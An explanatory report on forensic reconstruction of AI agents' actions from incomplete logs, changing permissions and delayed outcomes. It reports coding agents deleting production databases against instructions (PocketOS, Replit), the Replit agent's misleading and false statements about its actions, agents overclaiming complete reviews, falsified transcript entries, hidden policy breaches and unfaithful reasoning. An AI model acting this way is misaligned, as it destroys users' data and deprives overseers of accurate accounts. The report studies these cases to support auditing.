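# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from incomplete logs, changing permissions and delayed outcomes

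## What has to be reconstructed, and from which records?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. Agents fix code, answer customers, sort email and tidy files, often without anyone watching each step. If a folder goes missing or a customer receives the wrong refund, someone has to establish what the agent did, on whose authority, and what followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as a design principle, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the work and after it. They often have to rely on incomplete evidence because logs have gaps, access rights change while the agent is working, a person takes over halfway, or the damage surfaces months later.

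### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces text, and other software carries out the actions. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the software around the model the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools and the loop that connects them. At each step the model writes text, often beginning with some reasoning. The text may contain a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as delete a file or send a payment. The scaffold passes the request on and adds the result, or an error message, to the model's input for the next step. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop, and may take a handful of tool calls or thousands of steps.

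OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, can hand parts of a task to temporary sub-agents. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces this leaves on disk. The main agent's instruction appears in the sub-agent's file where a human's message would normally be, so an investigator who opened only that file could easily conclude that a person had given the instruction.

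The model only requests an action, and other software executes it, often on another company's systems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic can see its Claude models request financial trades but cannot determine whether anyone's system carries them out. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session.

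An action is consequential when it changes something outside the run and is hard or impossible to undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, and Claude judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call separately and some of the calls probably belonged to simulations. Still, it suggests that an investigator is usually looking for a few consequential steps in a long record of harmless ones.

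The command alone doesn't always show whether a step can be undone. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, yet such an email would not count as a change to the environment under the scheme in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026). The paper sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and treats only writing as changing the environment's state. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the service that carries it out. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that a single request removed the database and all its volume-level backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, explained that customers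 who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through its API took effect immediately, with no way for the customer to undo it. Railway later recovered the data anyway and has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

### The five questions

A reconstruction has to answer five questions about a consequential action:

1. What action took place? The answer needs the command, the object, the arguments and the time.
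2. Which agent took it? Sub-agents may have been at work, and other programs may share the agent's credentials.
3. What permission did the agent have at that moment? Rights can change during a run, and a valid credential can reach further than anyone intended.
4. Who was in control? A person may have approved the step, interrupted the agent or taken over the task.
5. What did the action cause?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers the next. Nobody disputes the deletion at PocketOS. But according to Abdelwahab, the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk, and when the agent used it, Railway's system responded as it would have to an automated deployment script. The token was valid, but that doesn't show whether anyone at PocketOS had meant the agent to have it. A log that identified callers by token alone would not even distinguish the agent from the script.

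Conventional security logging partly answers the first two questions. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which reproduces a control from the US standards body NIST, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. It does not require them to establish which permissions were in force at the time, or whether a person or a program was controlling the account. "Outcome" here most naturally means the immediate result, which would exclude a loss that surfaces half a year later.

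*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different set of five questions: what happened, in what context, whether an auditor can decide if it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The last concerns the records rather than the event, so it applies to every answer in the list above. The question about context mostly concerns control. Suppose the record shows that an agent read customer data and then sent an email, but omits that a policy check had blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with altered content, and that a human approved the second attempt. An auditor could not then tell a clean execution from a retry that got round the policy.

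Nian and colleagues also allow a check of a rule against a record to come out as undecidable, as well as complied or violated, though investigators may be reluctant to give that verdict. For example, a rule may require prior approval for every deletion. If the log format has no field for approvals and no other record supplies them, investigators can't determine whether anyone broke the rule, however many deletions are logged.

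### Why the outcome is not enough

If a folder is gone and the agent had delete rights, that does not show that the agent deleted it. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks, the sets of test tasks on which developers score agents. Most benchmarks report only pass or fail. They argue that this is too little to trust and that evaluators need log analysis, which they define as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during an evaluation.

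They argue that very different actions can end in the same result. An agent that repairs a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the repair from a later version of the code that it could access. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code repository. They cite an analysis of web agents working under a written policy, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. Cao and colleagues found something similar on τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, where between 27% and 78% of reported successes, depending on the model and the domain, involved a hidden breach of procedure. I would not rely on the exact range, because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested.

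A result can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a database entry that contradicted the answer key. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Similarly, an investigator may blame an agent for a bad result that was caused by a tool or by the instructions.

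The paper answers three objections. The first is that designers should simply build better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour in practice, and a success reached by a dangerous or lucky route may not carry over to a different setting. The third is that logs are so long that other language models have to read them, which is expensive, and those models can be unreliable too. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely yields more than additional runs would.

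Their own figures give this last objection some support. GPT-5, used as a reader, caught 23 of the 25 tasks that their manual review had found faulty, but it flagged 35 in all, so about a third of its flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and flagged 33. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, recommends settling that purpose first. When the search is for a rare event such as a deleted database, a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, since a person can check the few hits by hand.

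All of this evidence comes from evaluation runs. In a deployment, "a win is a win" loses its force, because the investigation usually begins with a loss, and different routes to that loss call for different remedies. An evaluator can normally arrange to keep the full log, but an investigator has to work with whatever records remain. Running the agent again will not reliably recover the missing information, because it may do the same task differently. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of recurring tasks instead.

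### Which records can answer the questions

The transcript is the record that the software around the model keeps of a run. It contains the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where available, and it is usually the richest source. OpenClaw's transcript stores each tool call with its arguments and an identifier. The result has the same identifier, so an investigator can match the two, along with a timestamp and an error flag. The reasoning needs more careful interpretation because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, the file contains only what the model's provider returned, which for several leading models is a summary, and models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. OpenClaw also does not keep the complete input the model received at each step. If a user edits a file outside the agent's tools, the transcript does not record the edit.

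A service log comes from the system the agent acted on and is independent of the transcript. It can confirm that the service received and executed a request, and it usually records the time and a credential, but it rarely contains the task or the reason for the request. The level of detail varies widely. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned, so an auditor can't tell what the call did. Operators also delete service logs after a retention period.

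For the third question, an investigator needs the permission history, a record of when access was granted and withdrawn. If nobody kept one, the investigator can use old configuration files instead. OpenClaw saves earlier versions of its settings, and the last version before the incident shows roughly what the agent could do at the time. Either record is evidence only of what the agent could do, since an agent with delete rights may have deleted nothing.

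Session records show which person or program was connected, through which channel and for how long. For example, messages that reach OpenClaw through Telegram can carry the sender's name, account number and the time. These records help establish who was in control, but an active account does not prove who was using it or show whether an agent was still working in the background.

State snapshots, such as folder listings, size readings, disk images and backups, record a system at one moment. If two snapshots differ, the change happened between them. In the laboratory, Gruber and Hilgert took a disk image, had the agent do one thing, took a second image and compared the two. They knew what had happened between the images because they had chosen the action. In an incident, several parties may have taken dozens of actions between two snapshots, and the comparison then shows roughly when a change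 happened but not who made it.

People's memories can supply what no system recorded, such as a spoken instruction or why someone stepped in. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that users may also be the only ones who know which accounts they let the agent use. But witnesses have interests that can affect what they emphasize. Two descriptions of the PocketOS case differ in this way, though they could both be true. The one in Computing stresses that the provider's system let one request wipe the backups, while the provider's stresses that the agent bypassed existing safeguards through an old endpoint.

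### The storage case

The following case is invented. On 3 March an agent tidies a firm's cloud storage, and a backup folder disappears.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The firm gives the agent delete rights |
| 10:30 | A listing shows the backup folder in place |
| 10:35 | The transcript goes blank |
| 10:39 | The agent receives its last access token |
| 10:40 | The firm revokes the delete rights |
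| 10:50 | An engineer takes over the task |
| 10:54 | The last token stops working |
| 10:55 | The transcript resumes |
| 11:00 | The hourly size reading shows the folder gone |
| About 1 June | The storage service deletes its log, after 90 days |
| 14 September | The firm discovers the loss, 195 days after the event |

An access token is a temporary pass that software presents with each request. In this case the storage service accepts a token until it expires, even if the firm has already withdrawn the rights it was based on. The transcript records both the engineer's commands and the agent's, so the blank leaves out both. The steps recorded before and after the blank include no deletion.

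The two snapshots show that the folder disappeared between 10:30 and 11:00. If the agent or the engineer deleted it through the tools that the transcript covers, it happened between 10:35 and 10:55. If someone else or an automated job deleted it, the wider window still applies. The exact minute matters for the agent because it had both the rights and a working token before 10:40, but only the token from 10:40 to 10:54. From 10:50 to 10:54, the engineer was also in charge, at least nominally.

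A single line in the storage service's log would probably have settled the first two questions, but the log had been gone for 105 days when the firm noticed the folder was missing.

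## Why are agents' logs incomplete or wrong?

In the storage case, the storage service's log and twenty minutes of the agent's transcript are missing. The service deleted its log on schedule, but nobody knows why the transcript went blank. The agent received a new access token at 10:39, four minutes into the gap, which suggests that the software around the model was still running. That software may renew tokens automatically, so the token doesn't prove that the agent was taking steps. If the agent was idle, the transcript is missing none of its actions.

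### Activity that no log captures

A transcript records what passes between the model and its tools. If an agent starts a script that keeps running in the background, the transcript includes the command that started it but usually not what the script does later. The script could delete files an hour after the run has ended, and an investigator who read only the transcript would find no record of it.

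Sub-agents' steps may be recorded outside the main transcript. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models files to review. Some models often delegated to sub-agents, including Claude Sonnet 5, which did so in 61 of 100 runs. The programs that ran the agents stored sub-agent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect those records and add them to the main transcript before they could tell which files the agents had read. Without this step, they would have blamed some agents for omitting work that their sub-agents had done.

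Other software can also change a request on its way to a tool. If a safety filter blocks a tool call, a log of the model alone will contain a request that never reached the service. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component. They also note that a log of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. If the model's provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, an investigator loses evidence of why the agent acted, but not of what it did.

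### Records that go missing or lose their labels

Software often holds log entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches, so a crash destroys the most recent entries. A restart may also wipe a temporary environment and any logs in it. Truncation does less damage, but it can remove the detail that matters. If a tool returns the names of 3,000 deleted files and the scaffold keeps only the first 100, the transcript shows that files were deleted, but not whether a particular file outside those 100 was among them.

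Busy services often keep detailed records of only a sample of requests. If a service keeps one in a hundred at random, any given deletion has a 99% chance of leaving no detailed record. Some services wait until each request has finished, then keep the records of those that failed or took unusually long. This helps engineers find faults, but it may discard the record of an unwanted deletion, because deletions normally succeed quickly.

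Operators also remove records to protect privacy. Redaction can remove a customer's name or the text of a message, which may be the only evidence of whom an action affected. Ezell and colleagues suggest using redacted logs in incident reports and giving complete logs to investigators who ask, but this works only if the complete logs have been kept. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

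A surviving record may still lack a usable time or identity. Without reliable times, an investigator can't tell whether a deletion came before or after someone withdrew the agent's rights. Identity is harder to preserve when a request passes through several services. Engineers deal with this by distributed tracing. The first program attaches an identifier to its request, and each service writes the identifier in its log and passes it on with any further request. One service that fails to pass it on breaks the chain. Suppose a customer service agent cancels an order, and the ordering tool then asks a payment service for the refund:

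| Log | Identifier | Caller | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A17 | Agent | Request to cancel order 5512 |
| Ordering tool | A17 | Agent | Order 5512 cancelled |
| Payment service | K02 | Ordering tool | £80 refunded |

The ordering tool did not pass on A17, so the payment service created a new identifier. Searching all three logs for A17 finds the cancellation but not the refund. The refund is recorded under the new identifier and looks like a routine request from the ordering tool. Its time and amount would probably be enough to link it to the agent if it was the only refund that minute, but not if the tool requested dozens of £80 refunds in the same minute.

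Falsified records are harder to notice than missing ones because they leave no gap to prompt a search. Both problems appeared in the evaluation runs behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most transcripts were missing a little activity and over 7% contained deliberately falsified entries.

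### Gaps that fall where the important events are

Losing records at random leaves an investigator with less evidence but doesn't bias what remains. Losses can bias the remaining evidence when the chance of losing a record depends on what it would have contained. Statisticians call data with such losses "missing not at random."

Suppose a firm has 1,000 runs, and in 100 of them the agent did something unusual. Crashes destroy the logs of 2% of the ordinary runs and 40% of the unusual ones, which leaves 882 ordinary logs and 60 unusual ones. The firm still has 94% of its logs, but it has lost 40% of the logs of unusual runs, which are the ones it most needs to see. Unusual runs make up 6.4% of the surviving logs but 10% of all runs.

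Crashes are more likely when an agent does something unusual, because the action itself can cause the crash. An agent may fill up the disk, stop the process that writes the log, or delete a file that the scaffold needs. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer was unusable. If the only transcript had been on that computer, the agent's mistake would also have made the transcript inaccessible. Recording may also stop when someone sees an agent misbehave and shuts it down or takes over.

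In the storage case, the firm revoked the agent's rights and an engineer took over the task during the twenty minutes missing from the log. The revocation may have been routine, so it doesn't show that the agent had done anything wrong. But it would be a mistake to assume that those minutes resembled the rest of the run.

Retention rules can bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Under Anthropic's 2025 retention periods, most conversations still stored after a year would have been ones with detected violations, because ordinary ones would have been deleted after 30 days. Violations would look far more common than they had been, and the records of undetected violations would be gone.

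### Can the agent's own account fill the gap?

Asking the agent may not fill a gap in the log, because a run normally leaves no memory in the model itself. While the session is open, the model can use earlier steps that are still in its input, but scaffolds often shorten or summarise those steps when the input gets too long. After the session closes, the model has only the records it is given, so it has the same gaps as the investigator and may fill them with plausible guesses.

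In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. According to his company, SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

In its first message, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent said the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last login. It later admitted running a database command without permission and said it had done so because it panicked. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's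 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that he tried a rollback and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The two reports differ on how he recovered the data, but if either is right, the agent was wrong about recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, so the agent's admission of the deletion was accurate. Its first message had left out its own role. No record could confirm or refute that it had panicked. SaaStr calls the agent's statement about recovery a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so the statement may have been a guess. The difference hardly matters to an investigator, because the agent made the false statement as firmly as the true one.

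Recovering the data may have put evidence at risk. According to a description of the rollback function quoted by the technology site The Stack, a rollback also reverts the AI's conversation context. It could therefore remove the part of the conversation in which the agent deleted the data. Investigators can preserve this record by copying the conversation before the rollback.

Lemkin's case is a single incident, well known because it went so badly. Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents misreport their work in 1,140 evaluation runs. They asked agents to review a set of files and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though the whole set fitted in each model's context window. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. In about two thirds of the misleading reports, the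 agent claimed a complete review, and in the rest it didn't mention the gap.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agents' tasks. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

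The figure for real work is lower, but it measures something different. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from developers' sessions with coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. It counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. In one session, an agent reported that its repair would ensure that the required database tables existed. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction for creating a table.

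Yang and colleagues also examined 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. For 56 of these, about one in seven, the records were not enough to determine what was wrong with the original claim. In such cases, the agent's admission needs checking as much as the claim it replaces, because the model wrote both, and it wrote the admission under pressure from a user who had already objected.

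Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The detector relies on the transcript, so it doesn't help where the transcript has gaps.

### Does stated reasoning show why an agent acted?

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may leave out something that influenced the agent, even though it looks like the best evidence of why the agent acted when it survives. Researchers test for this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version of the test. Researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly on its own, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches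 to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran tests of this type with six kinds of hint. Models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Disclosure seems to depend heavily on what the hint does. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, their reasoning may be least informative about the shortcuts that worked.

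Agents get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning seems to be even less complete about how that information affects their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted signs of a person's preferences, such as political leanings, in 5,000 test conversations. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then asked for an answer that the preference might sway, for instance on a county's vote about resettling refugees. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it. For all 15 models, this was less common when the text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of each piece of information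 narrowed a related gap on seven models and widened it on four.

All 15 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not carry over to closed models such as Claude or GPT. The models also gave opinions rather than taking actions, and the researchers had written the tool call for them. Some answers may have matched the preference by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Models followed the tool results slightly less often, so chance matches could explain part of the 77-point gap, but hardly all of it. For an investigator, this means that something an agent's reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the agent. For example, an agent may delete a folder because a document it had opened described the folder as obsolete, and its reasoning may never mention the document.

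The reasoning can still be useful evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation that leads to a refund of £412.60 is therefore better evidence than a one-line justification for a step that the model could have taken without reasoning. But as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out, even a high score on a hint test doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reasoning influenced the answer, or that the model mentioned everything that did.

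### Using an account as a lead

An agent's account is most useful when another record can confirm part of it. At Replit, the agent named the command it had run, so an investigator could look for that command in the database's own log. An investigator could also test the agent's statement about recovery by attempting a rollback. The agent's claim that it had panicked gave investigators nothing to check.

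An agent's report has to be confirmed by a record that the agent didn't write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls by sorting all three into the same six types of action. Because the agent wrote both the plan and the report, agreement between them adds little evidence, and agreement with the log is much stronger evidence as long as the log is reliable.

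In the storage case, the firm could give the transcript to the same model in September and ask what happened to the backup folder. Suppose the model answered that the engineer had asked for old backups to be removed. The transcript is blank for the relevant minutes, so the model might have invented this. It would still be worth asking the engineer and searching that morning's messages for such a request. If neither turned anything up, the firm would know no more about the folder than before it asked the model.

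## How can missing steps and their order be recovered?

An agent's own account can't fill a gap, but records made by other systems sometimes can. If a transcript is blank for twenty minutes, the service the agent acted on, the system that manages permissions, the office chat and the agent's own machine may each have recorded part of what happened. Investigators can combine such records in five steps:

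1. Collect every surviving record that the agent didn't write, and copy it before its retention period ends.
2. Join entries that concern the same action, using identifiers that appear in more than one record.
3. Put the events in order, and leave the order open where the evidence doesn't settle it.
4. List the histories that could explain the outcome, including the unlikely ones.
5. Eliminate every history that the evidence contradicts. The ones that remain are the candidate histories.

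Even a sparse log is worth collecting, because an entry with only a time and an identifier may still confirm an action whose details survive elsewhere. Nian and colleagues measure separately how many of the relevant actions appear in a log and whether each entry contains enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log can include most of the actions but too little detail to reconstruct them.

### Joining records

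The safest way to link two log entries is by an identifier that appears in both and that no other action shares. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links a tool's output to a later tool call only if a web address, full file path, file name or similar identifier matches uniquely. The file name report.pdf would not count as a match if three folders each contained a file with that name. This rule misses some real links but rarely creates false ones.

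*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) also links events that don't share a unique name. It groups tool calls that the model issued in the same message. If one step saves a value and a later step reads it, the software has logged both, so an investigator can look up the link. The paper also links a result that returns an identifier, such as a transaction number, to any later call that includes that identifier.

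In the refund example, the identifier A17 never reached the payment service. If the payment service had stored the order number, 5512, an investigator could have used that to link the records. With only the time and the amount to match, the link is an inference, and the investigator should label it as one.

Session identifiers can link a sub-agent's file to the main transcript. In OpenClaw, the tool call that starts a sub-agent contains the sub-agent's task and session identifier, and a separate index may record its parent. Gruber and Hilgert note that a clean-up setting can delete the index entry but leave the sub-agent's transcript on disk, and that an investigator can still use the identifier to match it to the main transcript. A scheduled job may write to the main transcript or to a separate file, depending on its settings, so an investigator can't conclude from the main transcript alone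 that no job ran.

Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in other logs but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. A crash could leave the same gap, so the mismatch shows where to look but doesn't prove that anyone altered the transcript.

### Putting events in order

Sorting the joined entries by timestamp gives a first timeline, but each computer has its own clock, and none is perfectly accurate. If two clocks may each be off by up to two seconds, timestamps from them that are less than four seconds apart don't show which event came first.

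Joined records can reduce this uncertainty, because a service can't receive a request before the scaffold sends it, and the scaffold can't receive a reply before the service sends one. Suppose an investigator finds this exchange:

| Event | Whose clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold sends a request | Scaffold | 10:32:10 |
| Service receives it and replies | Service | 10:32:07 |
| Scaffold receives the reply | Scaffold | 10:32:11 |

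The service must have replied between 10:32:10 and 10:32:11 on the scaffold's clock. The service's own clock showed 10:32:07, so that clock was three to four seconds behind. The investigator can correct the service's other timestamps by adding the same amount to them, provided nobody reset either clock in the meantime. Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct timestamps when they investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

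Some orderings don't depend on clocks at all. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" for systems whose parts communicate by messages. He used the word process for anything whose own events form a single sequence, such as one running program. Event *a* happened before event *b* if:

- both belong to the same process and *a* comes first in it; or
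- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message; or
- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Only an event that happened before another in this sense could have affected it. Lamport calls two events concurrent if no chain leads from either one to the other, whatever their timestamps.

Suppose the storage service's log had survived in the storage case, and it showed that the agent deleted the folder at 10:40:02, while the permissions system recorded that it withdrew the agent's rights at 10:40:00. The agent would seem to have deleted the folder two seconds after losing its rights. But if the two clocks could differ by five seconds, the deletion may have come first.

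Messages don't establish the order either. The storage service accepts a token without checking the permissions system, so no message passed between the two systems at that moment. The agent received its token at 10:39, before both events, but no chain of messages connects the events to each other. The investigator would have to report that the order is unknown, even though it determines whether the agent still had permission.

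A message between people could resolve this. If the person who withdrew the rights had already written to a colleague that the folder was gone, the deletion must have come before the withdrawal. It is therefore useful to combine chat messages and emails with the technical records, especially when the clocks differ too much to establish the order.

Lamport also showed how to arrange all events in a single sequence, using counters in place of clocks and an arbitrary rule for ties. Different counters can produce different sequences, and the events determine only the "happened before" relation. Similarly, a timeline sorted by timestamp may list some neighbouring entries in an order that nobody has established.

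### Tracing what depended on what

One event may come before another without influencing it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents' records, therefore doesn't count closeness in time as a dependency and requires an explicit relation, such as a program using a file. A provenance graph maps these relations. Its points are files, programs and people, and its arrows show what each one read, wrote or started.

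PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common vocabulary for such graphs. Its three main classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for them). An activity can use one entity and generate another. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions to this vocabulary, so an investigator can trace a result back to the prompt behind it.

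The demonstration uses a planned system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An AI agent chooses how to print each layer, and each decision feeds into the next. If a late layer is faulty, the graph shows which earlier decisions and sensor readings contributed to the fault. Developers have to add recording instructions to their code, and any tool without them leaves a gap in the graph. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

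Investigators of computer intrusions search such graphs backwards from the damage. They read the log from the latest event to the earliest, and keep an event only if it could have affected something already in the graph in time to matter. Suppose a sales report contains a wrong price:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Import program writes the price list |
| 09:05 | Report program reads the price list |
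| 09:06 | Report program writes the report |
| 09:10 | Agent edits the price list |

The search starts from the report and keeps the entries for 09:06, 09:05 and 09:00. It drops the agent's edit because the report program had read the price list before the agent changed it. An investigator who checked only who had last changed the list would have blamed the agent.

The search works less well when a program runs for a long time. A browser that has been open all day has read from hundreds of sources, and a graph that treats the browser as a single point links every file it saves to all of those sources. Security researchers call this dependency explosion. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who followed a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program. The graph linked the browser to 225 network connections,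 only one of which had delivered the program. The connection closest in time to the download was a different one, to Google.

One remedy is to divide a running program into units that each handle one request or message, and to link two units only when data passes between them. This cut the number of links in one example from 354 to 23. Across three staged attacks, the resulting graphs were about 41 times smaller on average than those built from standard system logs, and the extra recording slowed the programs by less than 1.4%.

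Agents are harder to divide in this way because the model's input at each step usually includes earlier steps, so an action could depend on anything the agent has read so far. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) calls the assumption that each step used every earlier step "full history." Under this assumption, the graph of a 200-step run has 19,900 links between steps, and Zhao found that such a graph reveals little beyond the size of the run.

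An investigator therefore needs to know where each link came from. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent itself reported. They put anything taken from the agent's stated reasoning in the last group, which they consider the weakest. They also point out that a log can't show whether the outcome would have been different without a given step, and that testing this takes an experiment such as a replay.

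Zhao notes that a recorded link shows that two steps touched the same resource, but doesn't establish that one relied on the other. Zhao also tested, on six collections of runs, whether graphs of these links help predict which runs fail. For comparison, Zhao built fake graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs did not predict failure better than the fake ones in any collection.

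This shows that a graph can be useful for prediction even if its individual links are wrong. It doesn't show that the links were wrong, because the test reduced each graph to four summary measures, and the rewiring could not change two of them. An investigation may depend on a single link, so someone should check that link directly, for example by confirming that the file's contents appear in the later command.

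### Finding every history that fits

A backward search finds what the log contains, but an investigator also needs to consider steps that no log recorded. Finite-state reconstruction does this with a model of the system. The investigator lists the system's possible states and the events that move it between them. Starting from the final state, the investigator finds every state and event that could have led there in one step, then repeats this for each earlier state. The investigator discards any path that conflicts with the evidence.

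Suppose a customer's account is closed, and the firm wants to know whether its agent closed it. An account can be open, frozen or closed. The agent can freeze or close an open account, a clerk can unfreeze a frozen one, and a program that runs at midnight closes any account that is still frozen. Working backwards from "closed" gives two possible last steps:

- The account was open, and the agent closed it.
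- The account was frozen, and the midnight program closed it. An earlier step must have frozen it, and only the agent could have done that.

If screenshots show that the account was open at 17:00 and closed at 18:00, the midnight program can't have closed it. The agent must have closed it, whether or not it froze the account first. Without the screenshots, it's also possible that the agent only froze the account, which a clerk could have reversed, and that the midnight program then made the closure final.

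The method can find histories that nobody had thought of, but the list is endless unless the investigator limits the number of steps, because the agent and the clerk could have frozen and unfrozen the account any number of times. Models also grow quickly with the number of settings, and a system with ten on/off settings has 1,024 states. If the model leaves out a way of closing accounts, such as a tool used by the support team, the method will exclude a history that may be true.

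Process mining, which uses event logs to study how organisations work, has a related way to repair incomplete logs. Analysts start with a model of the usual process, such as request, check, approve and pay. They compare the log with every path the model allows and choose the path that needs the fewest additions and deletions to match. If the log contains a request, a check and a payment, the repair inserts an approval between the check and the payment.

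A repaired log may be good enough for estimating how long refunds take, but it can badly mislead an investigation. The question may be whether anyone approved the payment, and the repair adds an approval only because the process normally has one. Repair also makes unusual runs look more ordinary, although those are the runs most likely to have lost records. It works better for services that always follow the same steps than for agents. In either case, investigators should keep inserted events separate from recorded ones.

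### Recording at the operating-system level

Some of these gaps arise because the transcript covers only what passes between the model and its tools. More activity goes through the kernel, the core of an operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and use the network. On Linux, operators can use eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the kernel without changing the agent's software.

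*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines these events with the messages between the agent and the model. Its monitor reads the messages before encryption or after decryption. It looks for events from programs that the agent started, directly or through other programs. It then checks whether an event followed a model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the event involved a file name, web address or command from that response.

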